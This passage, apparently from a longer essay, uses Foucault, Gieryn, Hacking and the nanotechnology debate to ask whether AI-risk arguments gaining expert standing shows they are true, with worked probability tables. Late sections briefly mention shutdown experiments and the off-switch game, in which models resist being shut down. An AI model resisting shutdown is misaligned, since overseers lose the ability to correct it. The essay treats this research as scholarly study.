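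*Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. The New Atlantis reports that it settled nothing and that Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children". The New Atlantis adds that a frightening claim may still be true. *The Drexler-Smalley Debate* traces the deadlock to different goals, methods and theories, and indicates one way to decide the dispute. Nobody had an assembler to examine, and no experiment then available would have settled the matter for both men.

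*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the debate as a struggle over what nanotechnology means, whose research belongs to it and who may speak for it. Kaplan and Radin stress that the answers affected funding, legislation and public support. In a talk on the same research, Kaplan drew attention to science journalism and editors' decisions. A "point–counterpoint" feature presents two people as equals even if most of the field regards one of them as an outsider.

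Nanotechnology researchers also found the speculation useful. *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) describes how bold promises gave the field legitimacy before people narrowed the term towards what laboratories could deliver. Drexler's vision could therefore help the field attract attention at first and embarrass it later.

Bennett and Sarewitz found that nanoscale research, worries about its consequences, and government support for studying those consequences developed surprisingly independently. Scholars of science and society took up the subject only when federal research money appeared in about 2001. As the funding explanation predicts, the money attracted researchers who had shown little interest before. But they studied the general social effects of nanotechnology, and the risk of runaway assemblers remained a marginal topic.

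### Which explanation fits all three?

Fame alone does not explain the change. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* about self-replicating machines. The warning received wide attention but did not enter the field's ordinary research. A critic's reputation could also work against a warning, as Smalley's probably did. Spending on a technology is not enough either, since governments gave nanotechnology billions of dollars without admitting Drexler's fears into expert debate.

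Evidence and restatement together fit the three cases best. Asteroid researchers had craters and a comet as evidence, and a catalogue to complete. AI researchers had increasingly capable systems and, from 2016, problems they could study on them. Drexler's supporters had calculations but no working assembler, and in 2004 Drexler co-wrote a paper arguing that useful molecular manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines. A warning seems to enter a discipline when its members can observe something relevant and know what to do next.

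Three cases cannot prove whether evidence, money or reputation brought about the change. The asteroid warning had evidence, prestigious supporters, money and a clear research task, so it does not show which of them was necessary. Nanotechnology shows that fame and general funding are not enough, but nobody tried a decade of generous grants specifically for research on runaway assemblers, so we don't know whether that would have worked. In AI, evidence and restatement of the arguments probably opened the subject to ordinary researchers, while money determined how many people worked on it and reputation determined how soon they said so in public.

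Astronomers can observe an asteroid on a collision course, whereas AI researchers have studied weaker systems and inferred what stronger ones might do. Experts therefore admitted the AI arguments on less direct evidence, which makes it more likely that money and reputation helped bring about the change.

### Boundary-work

Foucault describes the rules of a discipline but says little about who draws them up or what they gain by doing so. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) calls this activity boundary-work. Scientists do it by attributing selected characteristics to science in order to mark off other activities as non-science. Philosophers had long looked for a criterion that separates the two, but Gieryn studied how scientists draw the line in practice, when jobs, money and authority depend on it.

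Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public support for science. Tyndall described science as practical and empirical when he argued against the clergy. He encouraged an experiment to compare one hospital's death rates before and after the nation prayed for it, but nobody carried it out. Against engineers, who claimed the credit for steam engines and telegraphs, he described science as theoretical and valuable for its own sake. He emphasised whichever description helped him against the rival he faced, but Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical.

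Gieryn expects boundary-work when a profession wants to expand into another's territory, to keep authority and resources from rivals within its own ranks, or to protect its independence. The last aim explains a 1982 report from the American National Academy of Sciences. Officials feared that open publication was helping the Soviet military, and the panel replied that university research was basic knowledge and not the source of the leaks. To justify public funding, the same panel stressed how much basic research contributes to technology.

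This explains why the same people draw the line in different places on different occasions, which Foucault's lecture does not explain. In 2009 the AAAI panel treated fears of losing control as a matter for futurists and popular films. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues admitted part of the subject to expert debate as accidents in machine learning, but still placed Bostrom and Yudkowsky's institute among the futurists. Yampolskiy later drew the line so that many AI researchers fell outside it. Each boundary favoured the people who drew it, though there were also reasons for each.

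Gieryn's account of phrenology, the study of character from bumps on the skull, is a closer parallel. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept the phrenologist George Combe out of lecture halls and a university chair. Physiologists later adopted some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, phrenology's founder, but still did not admit Combe to the scientific community. A field can accept a problem while excluding its early advocates, and Foucault's account of how statements enter "the true" does not clearly separate these two outcomes.

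The interests Gieryn describes may explain why the anatomists wanted Combe excluded, but they don't settle whether bumps on the skull reveal character. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the part of the brain supposed to govern sexual activity was larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one, which made the claim harder to test. Hamilton's measurements counted against the claim regardless of what the anatomists stood to gain.

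## Does becoming admissible show that an argument is true?

William Hamilton could check a claim of phrenology by measuring. Nobody can check the whole AI risk argument that way, so people often judge it by its standing. Some supporters point out that experts used to laugh at it, others that experts now take it seriously, and both groups treat the experts' reaction as a sign that the argument is right. Foucault distinguishes truth from standing, which allows four combinations: an argument can be true or false, and either admitted to expert debate or excluded from it.

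| | In the true | Outside the true |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Mendel's ratios after 1900 | Mendel's ratios in 1866, on Foucault's account |
| **False** | Schleiden's denial that plants reproduce sexually | No example in the lecture |

People alive at the time can usually tell whether a claim is admissible by watching how experts treat it. They can't tell whether it is true in the same way, because the experts are still trying to find that out.

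Foucault calls Mendel a "true monster" whom science could not speak of, though historians would now put much of his paper in the left-hand column. The lecture gives no example of a false monster, since Foucault doubts that there are errors "in the strict sense" outside a discipline. Nobody has run a trial to refute the claim that dementia is a punishment for the sins of one's grandparents, so people who reject it have no refutation to cite.

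When a neglected claim turns out to be true, historians look for the person who made it first, but people mostly forget false claims without ever reaching a verdict on them. Anyone who reads the history of neglected ideas will therefore find a misleadingly large share of correct ones.

### Why the comparison with Mendel is circular

Experts' neglect of an idea is not a sign that it is true. Experts ignored Mendel, who was right, but Edinburgh's anatomists also shut out the phrenologist George Combe, who was wrong. Mendel's case therefore doesn't support the argument from neglect, which is that AI risk arguments are probably right because experts ignored them too.

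A supporter who likens the AI risk argument to Mendel's work rather than Combe's, on the grounds that both are correct, assumes what the comparison is meant to prove. We count Mendel among the neglected geniuses only because we know that later research supported him. A botanist in 1880 who had followed his work would have known that his rule held for peas and seemed to fail for hawkweeds. Knowing that few people had read Mendel would not have helped the botanist decide which result to trust. Later biologists decided by looking at more crosses. They did not endorse everything he wrote, and Foucault says only that Mendel's propositions came to appear correct "in large measure".

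Sceptics make the same mistake if they compare AI risk arguments to phrenology merely because both attracted enthusiasts. A fair comparison would use features that people could have observed before they knew the outcome. Mendel published counts that anyone with a garden could try to repeat, while Combe made his claims harder to test when the measurements went against him. We can reasonably ask which of the two a present-day forecaster resembles, but the evidence is then the forecaster's willingness to be tested, and Mendel's later fame adds nothing to it.

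### Why present standing is not proof

Admission to expert debate does not show that an argument is true either. Other supporters say there must be something in AI risk because leading journals now publish on it and governments commission reports on it, but Schleiden's theory of the embryo had that kind of standing too, and it was wrong. A field can also admit both a claim and its denial. Researchers debate Yann LeCun's expectation that defences will keep pace with AI as well as Roman Yampolskiy's view that nobody can control superintelligence, although the two cannot both be right.

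Admission is also far from agreement, since the median estimate of the danger in the AI Impacts surveys never rose above 10 per cent. Anyone who cites these researchers as authorities should also cite their doubts.

Still, expert attention is probably some evidence that an argument is true, because reviewers and grant committees do sometimes reject bad arguments for being bad. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often they admit good arguments than bad ones.

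### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that you give an argument a 20 per cent chance of being sound before you learn how experts treat it. Sound here means that its steps hold and the danger is real. Of 100 such arguments, 20 would be sound and 80 unsound. Suppose also that a field admits some of each.

| Chance of admission if sound | Chance of admission if unsound | Sound arguments admitted | Unsound arguments admitted | Chance that an admitted argument is sound |
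|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 48 | 11% |

If the field admits sound and unsound arguments equally often, the probability that an admitted argument is sound stays at 20 per cent. If the field is twice as likely to admit a sound argument as an unsound one, the probability rises to 33 per cent, and if it is eight times as likely, to 67 per cent. In the last row, the field admits unsound arguments more often because they are more exciting, so admission lowers the probability.

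Only the ratio between the two chances of admission matters. A strict field that admits 6 per cent of sound arguments and 3 per cent of unsound ones gives the same 33 per cent as the more generous field in the table. The sum is quickest with odds. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the first number by a ratio of two gives 2 to 4, or one chance in three. An even chance requires a ratio of four.

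In the same table, the field that admits 60 per cent of sound arguments and 30 per cent of unsound ones leaves out 8 sound and 56 unsound arguments, so an argument it dismisses has a 12.5 per cent chance of being sound. If the field instead admits 80 per cent of sound arguments and 10 per cent of unsound ones, the chance is about 5 per cent. The better a field is at telling good arguments from bad, the more its dismissal counts against an argument. A supporter therefore cannot count both the experts' neglect before 2014 and their attention since then in the argument's favour, unless the experts' judgement has changed in a way the supporter can explain.

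### Which facts would change the ratio

The right ratio depends on whether the field would have behaved the same way if the argument had been unsound. A donor already convinced of the danger will pay for research on it either way, so the existence of grants is very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If sceptical researchers tried to refute a specific claim, failed, and said so, that is stronger evidence, because their tests would more often have refuted an unsound claim.

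How closely people examined the argument also matters. Many of the AI experts surveyed in 2025 thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but had not heard of instrumental convergence, so they had probably not checked the fourth step of the argument. Their concern may still be well founded, but it is weak evidence that the step holds.

What admission shows also depends on which claim the field admitted. A cleaning robot may knock over a vase whether or not AI could ever wipe out humanity, so papers on such accidents bear only slightly on the extinction argument. Their admission may be strong evidence for the restated problem of accidents but almost no evidence for the original argument.

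Endorsements are also weaker evidence when people copy one another. Suppose that two prominent researchers each support the argument, and that each endorsement is twice as likely if the argument is sound than if it is not. If they reached their views independently, the two ratios multiply to four, and the probability that the argument is sound rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If the second researcher simply trusted the first, the ratio stays at two and the probability rises only to 33 per cent. Hundreds of signatures on an open letter may reflect only a few independent judgements.

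People who treat admission as evidence for an argument can easily count the same evidence twice. If you have already raised your estimate because language models improved so quickly, the fact that the same models impressed Geoffrey Hinton is a reason to raise it again only if you think he noticed something in them that you missed. Admission is therefore most informative to people who cannot examine the argument themselves, and it becomes less informative as they learn more about it.

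In principle, historians could estimate the ratio by listing old arguments from outside expert debate, recording which ones experts later admitted, and checking which were sound. But the record is lopsided, because so many of the unsound arguments have left no trace. Two careful people could study the same history of AI risk and estimate the ratio at two and at eight, and nothing in Foucault's lecture would show which of them was right.

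### By what standard was Mendel right?

The calculation assumes that an argument is sound or unsound regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Foucault seems to assume this too when he says that Mendel "spoke the truth". But he also says that the division between true and false has changed over the centuries, so one can ask by which standard Mendel spoke the truth in 1866.

Foucault concedes that the division is not arbitrary "on the inside of a discourse", but this does not quite answer the question, because he places Mendel outside the biological discourse of his day. He may mean that Mendel's statements were true by the standards of later genetics, which we now apply to 1866. Or he may mean that Mendel described the peas correctly before anyone was in a position to judge. This simpler reading has some support in the lecture, since Foucault allows that a person might speak the truth "in the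 space of a wild exteriority", where no discipline's rules apply.

However, in a 1980 interview quoted in Sabot (2009), *Archéologie du savoir et histoire des sciences*, Foucault said he had been struck by Nietzsche's idea that truth itself belongs to the history of discourse and is like an effect internal to a discourse or a practice. He was describing Nietzsche's view, though with evident sympathy. Taken literally, that view would mean that Mendel's ratios became true only when biologists had a practice to fit them into. That is hard to believe, because peas produced seeds in the same ratios before 1900 as after.

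Kusch (1991), in *Foucault's Strata and Fields*, is unsure what Foucault thought about this, at least for the natural sciences, but argues that his account of power and knowledge works either way. Kusch's example is the chemist Robert Boyle, who promoted experiments with an air pump in seventeenth-century England. Boyle and his colleagues refused to discuss spirits or self-moving matter. They accepted lawyers and priests as witnesses to an experiment, but not peasants. Kusch classifies these rules under Foucault's procedures and concludes that science as we know it would not exist without relations of power among the people who do it. He adds that this does not rule out true knowledge. Power helps explain which parts of reality people come to know and how they model them, and someone who believes that science discovers real things can accept that.

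Kusch's position is enough for judging AI risk arguments. Who got to speak at a conference may explain why researchers studied shutdown before other topics, but it is not a reason to discount what a model did when someone tried to shut it down.

### Hacking on candidates for truth or falsehood

Ian Hacking dealt with the difficulty more directly in a 1982 essay. In a passage quoted in Sciortino's *Styles of Reasoning, Human Forms of Life, and Relativism* (2016), he starts from Hamlet's remark that nothing is good or bad but thinking makes it so. Applied to truth, this could mean that thinking makes a statement true, or that thinking makes it true-or-false, so that the question of its truth can arise. Hacking was concerned with the second, weaker claim.

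Hacking meant thinking within a "style of reasoning", a broad way of finding things out that has its own objects, evidence and methods. He took a list of six from the historian A. C. Crombie: mathematical postulation, experiment, hypothetical models, classification, statistics, and explanation by historical development. For example, Euclid states that any prism with a triangular base divides into three equal pyramids. According to the historians whom Sciortino follows, Babylonian mathematicians worked on particular cases and had no practice of general proof. Hacking would say that Euclid's sentence was not yet a candidate for truth or falsehood for them. Once Greek mathematicians had developed proof, they could find out whether the theorem held, but they could not choose the answer.

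In *"Style" for Historians and Philosophers*, first presented in 1991, Hacking says that he took his word for this status, "positivity", from Foucault. But Foucault's conditions apply to one discipline in one period, such as nineteenth-century botany, while Hacking's styles serve many sciences at once. He thinks that all six styles on Crombie's list are still in active use.

Because of this difference in scale, Mendel's ratios were candidates for truth all along on Hacking's scheme, even if Foucault was right that they did not fit the biology of the day. Mendel experimented and counted, and by Hacking's dating, scholars had been reasoning with mathematical probabilities since about 1660. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people might understand a fast machine too late to stop it was also a candidate for truth. To assess it, his readers needed machines to study and a reason to make the effort,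 but not a new style of reasoning.

Hacking's scheme is more relevant when people disagree about what counts as evidence. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes rejected Boyle's air pump, and Sciortino quotes Hacking's view that their quarrel was about whether phenomena produced with laboratory apparatus are evidence at all. Complaints that shutdown tests on language models are contrived somewhat resemble Hobbes's objection. But most of today's critics accept experiments in general and doubt only that these tests tell us much about other situations. Further experiments could help settle that question.

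### The charge of relativism

If each style of reasoning sets its own standards, there may be no neutral way to say that one is better than another. Hacking drew this conclusion in 1982. Abimbola (2021), in *Reason versus Ian Hacking’s styles of scientific reasoning*, quotes him as saying that we cannot reason about whether other systems of reasoning are better or worse than ours, because propositions get their sense only from the method we use to reach them. Abimbola says that Hacking accepted some relativism as a consequence of his view.

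Abimbola also finds the view inconsistent. Geometry is supposed to be knowable without experience, so its theorems should not depend on a historical accident such as the appearance of Greek proof at a particular time. Hacking can answer this objection. People invented chess and could have invented another game, but whether a position is checkmate follows from the rules and not from the history.

A harder objection is that Hacking's criteria let in too much. Kowalenko (2018), in *Scientific styles, plain truth, and truthfulness*, argues that Renaissance medicine, medieval demonology and magical thinking all meet them. If so, a community could make its claims candidates for truth just by developing an elaborate enough way of arguing about them. Hacking accepts that styles can die, and suggests as an example the medicine of Paracelsus, a sixteenth-century physician who reasoned from resemblances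 between things. Hacking also thinks that some styles have better techniques for staying stable, with mathematics and laboratory science well ahead of classification. This partly separates laboratory science from demonology, but a stable practice can still be mistaken.

Hacking mainly replies that only the questions depend on a style. In 2000 he wrote that the world determines the answer to a clear question, and that the answers to questions people can actually investigate "have nothing to do with us". Sciortino thinks that this answers relativism about truth but not relativism about justification. Hacking can say that there is a fact about what cures a fever, but any reason he gives for trusting our trials over Paracelsus's resemblances already relies on our standards of evidence. In 2012 he acknowledged the charge but put off answering it for lack of space.

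Sciortino is right that the gap remains, but it matters less for AI risk than for comparing us with Paracelsus. LeCun and Yampolskiy both accept logic, experiment and statistics, so neither can dismiss the other's evidence as part of an alien style of reasoning. The closest they come to such a gap is over the probability of extinction. Some people regard "a 10 per cent chance of extinction" as a meaningful estimate, while others think no possible observation could show that 10 was right and 5 was wrong. Both groups can still use shared standards to debate the separate steps of the argument.

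A field that runs good experiments can admit sound claims more often than unsound ones, even if Hacking is right that the truth of a proposition "in no way explains" its acceptance by scientists. If he meant that true claims gain acceptance no more often than false ones, every ratio in the calculation about admission would be one, but his example shows that he means something milder. He may believe there was a solar eclipse because there was one where he was staying, and the eclipse is part of the explanation. He denies only that the truth of the sentence "there was an eclipse" adds anything further, so facts can still affect what experts come to believe.

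### Missing tests and substitute tests

How experts received an argument does not show whether it is sound, but it can help people find claims that nobody has checked. Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener was about whether machines have a will, not about how quickly people can react, so anyone who lowers their estimate of the risk because of it is assuming that Samuel tested a claim he did not address. Reassuring claims need the same scrutiny. For example, nobody has tested whether many AI systems would keep one another in check if they were much more capable than people.

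Researchers sometimes test a substitute for the original claim. The off-switch game and the shutdown experiments, for instance, leave out whether resistance to shutdown would succeed. Both are worth doing, but they support the larger argument only to the extent that the substitute is a fair one.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a sound argument would pass a test 90 per cent of the time and an unsound one 30 per cent of the time. If we initially put the chance that the argument is sound at 20 per cent, a pass should raise that estimate to 43 per cent and a failure should lower it to about 3 per cent. But if researchers instead test an easier claim, which holds 90 per cent of the time whether or not the original argument is sound, a pass leaves the estimate at 20 per cent, however carefully they ran the experiment.

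Testing a claim on a substitute can wrongly support it or wrongly count against it. Mendel and Nägeli had good reason to think hawkweeds were a fair test of a rule about hybrids, yet the plant made a good rule look wrong. Today's language models pose the same risk for AI safety research. Researchers study them because they are available, and they may differ from later systems in some way that nobody has noticed yet.
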